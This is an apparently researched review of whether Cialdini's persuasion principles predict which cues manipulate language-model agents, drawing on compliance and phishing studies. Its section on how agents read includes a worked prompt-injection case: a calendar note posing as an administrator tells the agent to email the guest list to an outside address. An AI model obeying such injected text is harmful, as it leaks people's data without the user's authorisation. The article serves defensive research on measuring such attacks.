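# Do Cialdini's influence principles predict which cues manipulate language-model agents?

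## Cialdini's principles, language-model agents and what it means to predict

The principles of influence are seven general reasons why people say yes to requests: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, liking, authority, scarcity and unity. The American social psychologist Robert Cialdini set out the first six in *Influence* (1984) and added unity later. Salespeople and fund-raisers use the principles to win agreement, and security researchers use them to explain phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link, give up a password or pay a false invoice.

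Companies now sell agents, which are language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) connected to tools that let them send email, click links and make payments for a user. An agent that handles someone's inbox reads the phishing messages written to deceive that person. If it responds to job titles and deadlines roughly as people do, defenders can use decades of existing research on compliance to identify which messages to worry about. Otherwise, relying on that research may lead them to focus on the wrong ones.

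### The seven principles

Cialdini began with laboratory experiments on college students and then spent nearly three years among people who persuade for a living. He answered newspaper advertisements for sales trainees, got inside advertising and fund-raising agencies, and took a job as a busboy to watch how waiters earned their tips. He concluded that practitioners use thousands of tactics, but that most fall into six groups, each based on one psychological principle. He left out self-interest, the wish to get the most and pay the least, because he took it for granted.

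Cialdini also argued that the tactics work because people cannot weigh every feature of every request, so they react to a single feature that is usually a good guide. For example, they take a high price as a sign of quality. Anyone who can fake the feature can trigger the same reaction.

- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a gift or favour. Diners tip more when the waiter brings a mint with the bill.
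- Commitment (or consistency): people like to act in line with what they have already said or done. Householders who have put a small road-safety card in the window are readier to accept a large billboard on the lawn.
- Social proof: people copy what many others are doing. A traveller picks the crowded restaurant over the empty one next door.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to those they like, and they tend to like people who resemble them, compliment them or cooperate with them. A buyer warms to a salesman who grew up in the same town.
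- Authority: people follow those who seem to have expertise or rank. Passers-by are likelier to give a stranger change for a parking meter if the stranger wears a uniform.
- Scarcity: people want more of what they can have less of. Sales of Concorde seats took off the day after British Airways announced the end of its London–New York service.
- Unity: people comply with those who share an identity with them. A graduate gives to the old college because the caller is a graduate too.

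The mint, the card, the uniform and Concorde are examples from Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a guide by Cialdini's own organisation.

An experiment can test a principle only through a cue, the particular wording or feature that applies it. A uniform, a framed diploma and a job title in an email signature are all cues of authority, but they may not be equally strong. Some cues also fit two principles. People might help a stranger wearing their team's football shirt because he is similar to them (liking) or because he belongs to their group (unity), so a researcher who writes a message to test one principle may well be testing the other.

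### Urgency and scarcity

Urgency, the pressure to act quickly, is not one of Cialdini's principles, but it is common in phishing. Researchers usually count it as scarcity, and Cialdini's own chapter on scarcity supports this. He describes a "limited-number" tactic, in which the seller says that only a few of the cars are left, and then a "deadline" tactic, in which the offer ends on a certain day. Both limit availability. In *Lumen*, Shi, Silva and colleagues (2021) had students label about 3,000 texts, including phishing emails, and one of the labels was "Scarcity/Urgency/Opportunity". Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) also define scarcity as limited time or quantity in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, a test of agents that browse websites. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) include urgency in their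 definition of scarcity, saying that limits cause discomfort, which leads people to decide fast.

Still, a deadline and a rare good may work differently. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, pooled 416 effect sizes from 131 studies of shoppers. They argue that a limited edition appeals because few others will own it, while a half-empty shelf appeals because it shows that many others want the product. With a deadline, anyone who acts in time gets the product, and buyers hurry to avoid regretting a missed offer. Time limits worked best for purchases that buyers care about and think over, short supply for experiences, and high demand for practical products.

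A deadline can also work by cutting deliberation short, as one of Cialdini's own cases shows. A vacuum-cleaner company taught its trainees to say they could never return, and the sales manager explained that this kept customers from thinking the deal over. It is not obvious that a deadline could do this to a language model, because mentioning one in a message does not reduce the time the model has to deliberate.

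At least one phishing experiment has tested time pressure and limited quantities separately. Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023), in *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, asked 271 British adults to imagine working for a technology supplier and say whether they would respond to each of 30 emails. For an email about an invoice, 87.5% said they would respond when it included time pressure and 70.5% when it mentioned limited quantities. For an email about errors in pay or leave, the figures were almost the same, at 77.5% and 76.4%. So an effect that a study attributes to scarcity may be due to deadlines, and the two cues are only sometimes interchangeable.

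### How an agent reads and acts

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to a program and gives the model standing instructions that cover what the agent is for, which tools it has and what it must not do. The user adds a task. The model then writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as "open the calendar". The program carries out the request and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text. The model reads all the text again and writes the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit.

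The developer's rules, the user's task and the tool output all reach the model as text in one context. In the web test by Korgul and colleagues, for instance, each observation contains the user's task, the history of the exchange and the content of the current page. Developers mark who supplied each part, but the marks are also text, and the model has to learn to give them weight. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Such training makes models less likely to follow untrusted instructions, but doesn't rule it out.

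Suppose a user asks an agent for the time and room of Thursday's team meeting. Someone outside the team has edited the calendar entry, adding a note after the room number in the location field. The note claims to be from the calendar's administrator and says that readers must email the guest list to an outside address before they use the entry. When the agent opens the calendar, the tool output includes the time, the room and the note. The cue is the administrator's title, and the request is to send the list. At the next step, the model either tells the user the time and room or writes an email.

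Sending the list is unsafe because the user did not authorise it and it harms the guests. Reading the note, or showing it to the user and asking what to do, is not unsafe. An agent that gets confused and never reports the room has failed at its task, but it has not acted unsafely.

An attack is harder to classify when the note asks only for a click on a link. Korgul and colleagues count the click itself as a successful attack, reasoning that the attacker controls everything the agent reads from then on. Other researchers count only a completed harm several steps later, so success rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

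### Direct requests, indirect prompt injection and social engineering

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read while working for somebody else, whereas in a direct request the person typing to the model asks for what they want. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection by a mismatch of authority, in which outside content steers the agent although its source has no legitimate standing to direct it. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), they only need to get text into a web page, an email, a document or a database record that the agent will consult.

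*AgentSys* (2026) gives reasons why this can do more damage than a malicious user could. An innocent user triggers the attack just by asking the agent to fetch something, the agent may have access to files and code as well as text, and one attacker can plant the attack in many pages at once.

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving up information or taking a harmful action. OpenAI calls prompt injection a type of social engineering and compares it to phishing. The comparison suits the calendar note, which imitates an office notice. It suits other injections less well, because some consist of a bare command or a string of odd characters that happens to make a model more likely to comply. Cialdini's principles don't cover either kind. Conversely, social engineering can be direct, as when a caller falsely tells a bank's customer-service agent that he is the account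 holder.

The route also changes the right response. Administrators do email employees, so a person who gets such a notice has to judge whether it is genuine. An agent could in principle skip that judgement, because it should not take orders from text in a location field, whoever signed it. In practice it cannot ignore the field altogether, since the user would want to know if the note said that the meeting had moved to another room.

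### Attack success rate, matched controls and lift

The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. Estimating it takes many attempts because models' outputs are partly random. When Korgul and colleagues ran the same calendar injection twice on one model, the model followed the link in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in the other.

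Measuring a cue's effect requires a matched control, which is a message similar in length, tone and context that lacks only the cue. Without one, a high compliance rate does not show that the cue had an effect, because an agent that sends the guest list to anyone who asks will also send it to someone who claims to be an administrator.

A study by the psychologist Ellen Langer, as Cialdini retells it, shows how much the measured effect of a reason depends on the choice of control. Someone with five pages to copy asked people queuing at a library copier to let her go first. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she added that she was in a rush, 94% agreed, and when she said only that she had to make some copies, which gave them no real reason, 93% agreed. The real reason therefore raised agreement by 34 percentage points over the bare request, but by only one point over the empty reason.

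Tests of the calendar note can run into the same problem. Deleting the sentence about the administrator removes the title, but it also shortens the note and leaves it unexplained. A better control keeps the sentence and attributes it to an ordinary guest.

Lift is compliance with the cue minus compliance with the matched control, in percentage points. Here are invented results for two agents, each of which met both versions of the note 200 times:

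| Agent | Administrator's note | Matched control | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 8 points |
| B | 24 of 200 (12%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 10 points |

Agent A is more dangerous to deploy, but its results are weaker evidence about authority, because most of its failures would have happened without the title. For two rates *p* and *q*, each from *n* attempts, the 95% margin of error on their difference is roughly 1.96 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*]. The margin is 8.6 points for agent A, so its 8-point lift could be chance. For agent B it is 4.9 points, so a 10-point lift is very unlikely to be chance.

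Lift is also a weak measure when the baseline response rate is high, because the rate can't rise much further. In the experiment by Raywood-Burke and colleagues, 83% of people would have responded to the invoice email with no persuasion technique in it, so no cue could have added more than 17 percentage points.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that Cialdini's principles predict which cues manipulate language-model agents can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

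The weakest claim, about effect, is that a cue that raises compliance in people also raises it in models, so that lift is above zero. This would be false if the administrator's title made no difference, or if it reduced compliance because the model had been trained to treat official notices as suspect. Even if the claim held for all seven principles, a defender would not know which to guard against first.

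A bolder claim is that the principles rank in the same order for models as for people, so that if authority moves people more than liking does, it should also move models more. This assumes that people have a consistent order, which the results from Raywood-Burke and colleagues give some reason to doubt. For an invitation to a conference, authority had a lift of 45.3 points, urgency 13.6 and scarcity 11.4. For the email about pay or leave, urgency had a lift of 26.2 points, scarcity 25.1 and authority 19.2. The order changed with the subject of the email, even though the same people responded to both in one sitting. If a model's order differs from the order in a human study, the reason may just be that the cues were tested in a different setting.

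The most demanding claim is that whatever strengthens or weakens a cue in people does the same in models. In people, authority raised responses by 45.3 points when the email was about the conference, but by only 6.3 points when it warned of losing access to a work account, an increase the researchers did not find significant. Urgency lowered responses from 46.9% to 25.1% when the email asked people to fill in a survey. Each combination of cue and subject had only one email, so some of these gaps may come from accidents of wording, and participants only reported what they would do. To test the claim on agents, a researcher has to measure lift in at least two settings and check whether it changes in the same direction as it does for people. Few designs allow that, though this is the claim defenders would most like to have, since they could use it to predict the settings in which the note in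 the calendar is likely to work.

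## What experiments on people found

Since the 1950s psychologists have measured how much persuasive cues change what people do, but they have tested some cues more than others. More than a hundred experiments have repeated the classic study of social proof, while the textbook result for scarcity comes from one experiment with a jar of cookies.

### Authority

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. Each volunteer acted as the teacher, while one actor played the learner in the next room and another played the experimenter. The experimenter told the teacher to punish each wrong answer with a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the learner cried out and later stopped responding. In this version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

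Milgram ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which obeying meant stopping the shocks. Of the 740 people in these versions, 323 (43.6%) gave the last shock, but the rate varied enormously with the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The volunteer read out the words while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
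| Standard version, with the learner crying out next door | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The experimenter left and put a fellow volunteer (an actor) in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| The volunteer held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter left and told the volunteer to carry on alone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
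| Two fellow teachers (actors) refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The volunteer chose the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The last row is the closest to a matched control in Milgram's work, because the scientist was present but gave no order to raise the voltage. Compared with that control, the order had a lift of 60 percentage points. That is the effect of a direct command from a scientist, and we can't tell from it how much his status contributed.

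The evidence on status is weaker than textbooks suggest. A fellow volunteer who took charge got more obedience than a scientist who left the room. In another version, a fellow volunteer only suggested shock levels, and 4 of 20 people continued to the end. Haslam and colleagues think the lack of an order explains this low figure better than the volunteer's lack of legitimate authority, although textbooks often cite the figure as proof that people ignore illegitimate authorities. When they separated the factors statistically, obedience was higher under an illegitimate authority, but they warn that this result may be unreliable because the factors overlapped.

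The prestige of the setting made little difference either. Milgram repeated one version in a dingy office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where 19 of 40 people obeyed fully. He had already run that version twice at Yale with different actors, and 26 people obeyed fully in one run and 20 in the other. Changing the actors therefore made about as much difference as leaving the university. A job title in an email signature is more like these small changes in status than like a man in the room giving orders.

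Later researchers could not ethically repeat the whole procedure. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped his 70 participants at 150 volts, when the learner first protests, because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed that point had continued to the end. Obedience was only slightly lower than Milgram had found 45 years earlier. Seeing one other person refuse made no difference, although in Milgram's experiment seeing two people refuse had reduced full obedience to 10%. In Poland, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, also stopped at 150 volts and left out the learner's final plea to be released. Of the people who only tested the learner, 36 of 40 pressed every switch, compared with 31 of 40 who had first taught the learner the material, a difference that could be chance.

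Psychologists still disagree about why people obey. Milgram thought they enter an "agentic state", in which they carry out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. Others argue that participants identify with science and want to help it. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested this with an online version of the task, telling some participants that they were advancing neuroscience and others that they were advancing social science. The neuroscience group completed more trials in two studies, but not in a third. People may also obey because they dread confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's versions in which full obedience averaged 55% when stopping meant defying the experimenter face to face, and 11% when it did not.

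Charles Hofling's 1966 study of nurses suggests that dread of a confrontation does not fully explain obedience, because the nurses obeyed an order given by telephone. Simply Psychology's study guide, *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, describes how a stranger calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade telephone orders. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. All but one of the nurses started to give the drug before an observer stopped them. About half of those who complied had not noticed the overdose, and the rest assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe.

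Hofling had no control condition, so his 95% compliance rate doesn't show how much the doctor's authority increased compliance. The rate also depended on the circumstances. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses using the name of a doctor they knew, ordered an overdose of a familiar drug (Valium), and let the nurses consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give it. Because all three conditions changed at once, we can't tell which one lowered compliance. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, which Simply Psychology considers the most trustworthy evidence on the point, 24 of 48 paediatric resuscitation teams followed a senior doctor's wrong drug order.

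Hofling also described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse. These were different people in a different hospital from those who received the call, so the size of the gap between what nurses say and what they do is uncertain, but it is a reason for caution about any study that asks people how they would respond to an authority.

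### Social proof

Solomon Asch's experiments in the early 1950s set the pattern for research on conformity. He seated a student among actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. People judging without this pressure made almost no mistakes. According to *Conformity*, an open-textbook chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, the students gave the wrong answer on 32% of those 12 rounds, and three-quarters of the students conformed at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticises the usual retelling for neglecting the other 68% of answers, in which students did not go along with the group.

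Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) reviewed 133 experiments with 4,627 participants from 17 countries, and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries. It measured the effect as the difference in average errors between people with and without group pressure, divided by the standard deviation of errors among those under pressure. The average effect was 0.90 in the United States, 0.56 in France and 1.42 in Japan, according to *Two Key Studies of Cultural Dimensions*, a revision guide from Save My Exams.

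Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's conformity experiment in Bern with 210 people and still found an error rate of 33%. When they paid participants a franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. They also had actors state opinions on political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and participants conformed 38% of the time.

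Conformity depends heavily on the group being unanimous. When one actor gave the right answer, Asch's students went along with the others only 5% of the time. He found little conformity with one or two actors and a sharp rise with three. Adding more actors did not increase it further, though later analysts have disputed that finding. Bond and Smith review evidence that people conform more when the others resemble them or belong to their own group, and when they answer in front of the group.

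Psychologists distinguish between conforming because other people's answers seem to be evidence of what is true (informational influence) and conforming to avoid standing out (normative influence). An experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, suggests that the balance between the two depends on how hard the task is. Ninety people tried to identify figures they had seen, after two actors had given wrong answers. A prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. The sample was small, but the result makes sense if people who were unsure of their own memory thought the others remembered better.

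The student in Asch's experiment could see and hear the majority, whereas advertisements and emails usually just claim that one exists. The evidence that such claims influence people is less consistent. In *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) put different cards in hotel bathrooms. Towel reuse was 35.1% with a card that appealed to the environment and 44.1% with one that said most guests reused their towels. In a second experiment, the most effective card referred to previous guests in the same room, with 49.3% reuse against 37.2% for the environmental card. Sharing a room number is a trivial similarity, so this looked like good evidence that people follow others in their own situation.

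*A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) tested the cards in two German hotels and found that messages about other guests worked no better than the environmental appeal. Towel reuse was already high there, which left less room for improvement. *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Can Reconcile Seemingly Inconsistent Results* (Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers, 2016) combined the published towel experiments and concluded that together they supported an effect of messages about other guests. Written claims about what most people do probably work, but the result in one hotel is a poor guide to the result in another.

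### Reciprocity

In the classic experiment on favours, a small study called *Effects of a Favor and Liking on Compliance* (1971), Dennis Regan had male students rate paintings alongside a partner who was secretly his assistant. During a break, the assistant sometimes brought the student back a Coke. He later asked the student to buy raffle tickets, and students who had received a Coke bought about twice as many as those who had not. To vary how much the students liked the assistant, Regan also let some of them overhear him being rude on the telephone. Among students who had not received a Coke, those who liked him more bought more tickets, but liking made no clear difference among those who had. The students who received a Coke seemed to feel obliged to return the favour whether or not they liked him.

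A bigger favour can create a stronger sense of obligation. For *Gift Exchange in the Field* (2007), the economist Armin Falk worked with a charity that sent about 10,000 letters asking for money for children in Bangladesh. Some letters included no gift, some included one postcard, and some included four. Compared with no gift, one postcard raised the number of donations by 17% and four raised it by 75%. This is better evidence than the raffle-ticket experiment because people were making real charitable donations.

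The door-in-the-face technique applies reciprocity to concessions. The requester asks for something excessive, gets a refusal, and then asks for less. The other person may feel obliged to concede something in return. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. When this was the only request, 17% agreed, compared with 50% of students who had first refused to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. A third group heard about the larger commitment without having to refuse it, and 25% agreed to the zoo trip. The contrast with a larger request therefore can't account for most of the increase.

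In *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated that experiment in Germany with many more participants and found similar rates. The technique has a weaker effect across the wider literature. In *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), Feeley, Anker and Aloe found a correlation of about 0.13 between using the technique and getting a verbal yes. The correlation was about 0.05, and not statistically significant, for whether people then did what they had agreed to do, which is the more relevant measure when counting harmful actions.

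### Scarcity and time pressure

For *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975), Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole offered students a cookie from a jar that held either ten or two. Students rated the cookies from the jar of two as more desirable and thought they should cost more, but didn't rate them as tasting better. Ratings rose further when the experimenter replaced a jar of ten with a jar of two in front of the student. They were highest when the stated reason for the swap was that other participants had wanted the cookies, which also involves social proof.

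One common explanation for scarcity's effect is that rare things are often good, so people use rarity as a shortcut for judging quality. Another is that people dislike losing a freedom they had, a reaction the psychologist Jack Brehm called reactance. This would explain why a dwindling supply had more effect than a constantly low one. Michael Lynn's *Scarcity Effects on Value* (1991) pooled the early experiments and confirmed that scarcity generally makes things seem more valuable. The much larger analysis of shoppers by Barton and colleagues measured what people intended to buy. Neither analysis tested whether scarcity makes people agree to something they would otherwise think wrong, so the evidence for using scarcity to predict unsafe actions is weaker than the evidence for using authority.

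Time pressure has a separate literature, and one of its best-known studies involved no persuader. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students to another building past a man slumped in a doorway. Among students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those told they were late. Hurry apparently narrows what people notice or feel able to deal with. This may partly explain why so many of Hofling's nurses missed the dose on the label, but the caller always claimed to be in a rush, so the study can't show whether hurry made a difference.

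### Commitment, liking and unity

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966) introduced the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In the first of their two experiments, they telephoned housewives in California and asked them to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. Of those who heard only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

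In the second experiment, only 17% of householders agreed to a road-safety billboard when asked with no earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign about safe driving. An unrelated first request, to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, also raised agreement, to nearly half. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. A need to be consistent with one particular promise would not explain the petition's effect.

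These effects are unusually large. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies it reviewed showed no effect or the opposite effect. The technique works best when people actually carry out the first request and when that request is substantial enough for them to learn something about themselves.

To test liking, Burger, Messian and colleagues studied a superficial similarity, a shared birthday, in *What a Coincidence!* (2004). An assistant asked students to read an essay and write a page of comments. Of the students who believed they shared her birthday, 62% agreed, compared with 34% of the others. Unity has less compliance research, partly because Cialdini added it so late. Its support comes largely from work on group loyalty. In *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), for example, Balliet,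 Wu and De Dreu found that people cooperate more with members of their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Most of the experiments they reviewed were games about sharing money, so they don't directly test an appeal such as "as a fellow graduate".

### When people notice the persuasion

All these cues become less reliable when the target recognises them as tactics. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright explained why in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). People learn over their lives how persuaders behave, and once they identify a tactic, its meaning changes. For instance, someone who recognises a free gift as a sales method no longer feels indebted. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) pooled experiments on warnings and found that people warned of a persuasion attempt were generally less persuaded by it. But some moved towards the persuader's view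 before hearing the message, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later.

Recognising a tactic in use is more useful than knowing that it exists, and people tend to think that tactics work on others rather than on themselves. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements featuring real experts from those featuring, say, an actor dressed as one. Afterwards the fake experts persuaded them less and the real ones more. The training worked best when the researchers first showed students that they had just fallen for a fake. Simply Psychology reports a result from 2025 that is consistent with this, in which Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults how they would behave in Milgram's experiment. Telling half of them about the original 65% obedience rate did not significantly change their predictions about themselves.

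Open coercion can also provoke resistance. Milgram's experimenter had four set phrases for people who hesitated. The first three were fairly mild, and the fourth told them they had no choice. Grzyb and Dolinski note that the first three usually kept people going, but the fourth always led to refusal. They point out that the fourth also contradicted an earlier promise that volunteers could leave whenever they liked, so people may have refused because of the broken promise as much as the order.

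### Why there is no general ranking

These results don't support ranking authority as the strongest principle and scarcity as one of the weakest, because the experiments measured such different things. Milgram counted people who gave the final shock, Asch counted wrong answers, Regan counted raffle tickets, and Worchel's students rated cookies. The control conditions also differed. Asch's controls made almost no errors, while Goldstein's control card was itself a persuasive appeal that worked on a third of guests.

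Even on a common scale, the ranking of the principles depends on which experiments represent them. For social proof, the American versions of Asch's experiment show an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations, while Goldstein's first towel result comes to roughly 0.2 on a similar scale. For reciprocity, the door-in-the-face correlation for verbal agreement comes to about 0.25. Social proof would therefore rank above or below reciprocity depending on which of the two experiments was used. Results for authority vary just as much. Nearly all of Hofling's nurses complied, but only 2 of Rank and Jacobson's 18 did.

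A fair ranking of the principles would need the same people to face the same request with a different cue each time, and the cues would have to be equally strong examples of their principles. Researchers can arrange the first part, but they have no scale for comparing the strength of a doctor's title with that of a free Coke or a nearly empty jar. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-wrote, tested all seven principles on a chat model. He and his co-authors warn that their results reflect the particular wording they chose for each principle and do not show that any one principle is superior.

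## What phishing studies found

Phishing offers a fairer test of the principles than the classic compliance experiments, because almost every phishing email makes the same request, to click a link. A researcher can keep the request the same, change the cue and count how many people click. Researchers have done this since about 2014, and their results conflict. Authority was the strongest cue in some studies and the weakest in another, and in one study it made people suspicious.

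### What attackers write

Some studies count the principles in real phishing emails. Khadka (2024), in *Persuasion and Phishing*, analysed 200 emails from an online archive of reported scams, 20 from each year between 2014 and 2023. Reciprocity appeared in 129 emails, authority in 116, liking or similarity in 98, scarcity in 68 and social proof in 7. In the emails that used authority, the sender typically posed as a bank or a technology company or gave orders. Khadka notes that earlier counts differed, with authority and scarcity most common in one from 2014, and liking and similarity most common in one from 2015.

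These counts show what attackers use, which may differ from what works. A fake bank notice has to name the bank, whether or not the name persuades anyone, and genuine notices do too. The archive also contains only emails that someone recognised as fraudulent and reported, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

The counts show which cues people have had practice resisting. Someone who has deleted a hundred fake bank notices may have learned to distrust official-sounding email but rarely seen a phishing email that describes what other customers have done. If practice mattered most, social proof would fool people more than authority does. It did in one large experiment, but authority fooled students more when they judged emails in a laboratory.

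### Asking people to judge emails

In the laboratory study *Breaching the Human Firewall*, Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015) showed 121 students at an Australian university the same 12 emails. Four were genuine, four were generic phishing emails modelled on attacks that had recently succeeded at the university, and four were spear-phishing emails, which an attacker writes for a particular person or group. In each set of four, one email appealed to authority, one to scarcity, one to social proof and one to none of these. Students rated on a five-point scale whether it was okay to click the link in each email.

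The students judged the link safe 77% of the time in genuine emails, 71% in spear-phishing emails and 37% in generic phishing emails. The spear-phishing emails differed from genuine ones only in where the link led. The researchers had told the students how to check a link's destination, but 45% of them did not call any spear-phishing link unsafe.

Emails with an authority cue received the highest safety ratings, about a third of a point above those with scarcity or social proof cues. They scored only 0.2 points above emails with no cue, a difference that could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that adding an authority cue makes people trust the link more. By subtraction, emails with scarcity or social proof cues scored about 0.1 points below those with no cue.

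Butavicius and colleagues also calculated how well students could tell fraudulent emails from genuine ones that used the same cue. On this measure 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means none:

| Type of phishing | Authority | Scarcity | Social proof | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Generic | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

When emails used authority, students could not distinguish spear-phishing from genuine mail. In generic phishing, they did worst when there was no cue, and any of the three cues helped them spot the fraud. The researchers suggest that people have seen so many crude attempts at persuasion that they have learned to resist them. They also offer the simpler explanation that pressure looks out of place in an email that shows no knowledge of its reader, which makes the fraud easier to spot.

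*SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022), a review of 45 studies of why people fall for phishing, describes another judgement study, by Lawson and colleagues. People were more likely to classify an email as phishing when it used authority or scarcity, and more likely to call it legitimate when it used liking. This looks like the effect that Friestad and Wright described in consumers, who resist a tactic once they recognise it. A friendly tone may be harder to recognise as a tactic than a threat from someone in authority.

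Judgement tasks let researchers control the emails and measure how people treat genuine mail, which studies that send only phishing emails cannot measure. But people sorting emails for a researcher are paying attention to them. In an experiment that Zhuo and colleagues describe, participants who knew the study was about phishing did significantly better than those who did not know. Participants can also be less careful than usual, since a wrong answer has no consequences for them.

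For *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) had 224 people judge whether emails were legitimate. Some were asked to answer more quickly, and they made more errors. A deadline in an email may have the same effect if it makes the reader hurry, but the experiment did not test urgent wording.

### Sending people simulated phishing

Field experiments send harmless imitations of phishing to people's ordinary inboxes, which avoids the artificial attention of a judgement task. *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks* (Wright, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) was the first large test of Cialdini's principles and sent messages to more than 2,600 people in this way. Messages worked better when they left readers feeling that the choice was their own, and less well when they relied on an invented shared past, such as an earlier dealing with the sender. Butavicius and colleagues report that authority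 was the least effective technique in this experiment, which makes sense if an order from above leaves readers little feeling of choice. They add that a 2015 field study by Halevi and colleagues found authority the most effective.

Two studies of employees compared authority with urgency. In *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (2018), Williams and colleagues rated the authority and urgency of nine simulated spear-phishing emails that had been sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. Employees were more likely to click when an email contained authority cues. In *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks* (2020), De Bona and Paci tested 191 employees of an Italian company and found them more vulnerable to urgency than to authority.

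These two results are compatible because authority can increase clicks, as Williams and colleagues found, and still increase them less than a deadline does. Much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from confusing whether a cue works with whether it works best.

With 62,000 recipients, the researchers in the first study could estimate each email's click rate very precisely, but they had only nine emails from which to work out why the rates differed. If the emails with authority cues also happened to be about more interesting subjects, sending them to another 62,000 people would not reveal it. A better design uses many emails for each cue. *Influential factors of Phishing awareness training* (Sutter, 2022) shows that this is feasible, with 144 different simulated attacks and more than 31,000 participants.

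The best evidence that the ranking depends on the reader comes from *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks* (Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2017), which compared 100 adults aged 18 to 37 with 58 aged 62 to 89. Participants installed a browser plug-in that recorded the web pages they visited. For 21 days they received one simulated phishing email a day, without knowing it was part of the study. Younger people were most susceptible to scarcity and older people to reciprocity, while authority worked on both groups. Emails on legal matters worked best in both groups.

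Lin and colleagues published a fuller analysis in *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (2019). It has the same numbers of younger and older participants and the same 21-day procedure, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence. Overall, 43% of participants clicked at least one link, and older women were the most susceptible. Younger participants clicked less as the study went on, but older participants did not. Oliveira and colleagues report that 12% clicked more than once, so most people who clicked did so on only one email in three weeks. The comparisons between cues, and between age groups within each cue, therefore depend on a small number of clicks.

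Social proof was the most successful principle in an experiment by Taib and colleagues on more than 56,000 staff of a multinational financial company. In *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy*, Khadka, Ullah and colleagues (2024) contrast that result with other studies in which authority, consistency and reciprocity were the most successful and social proof and scarcity were the least successful.

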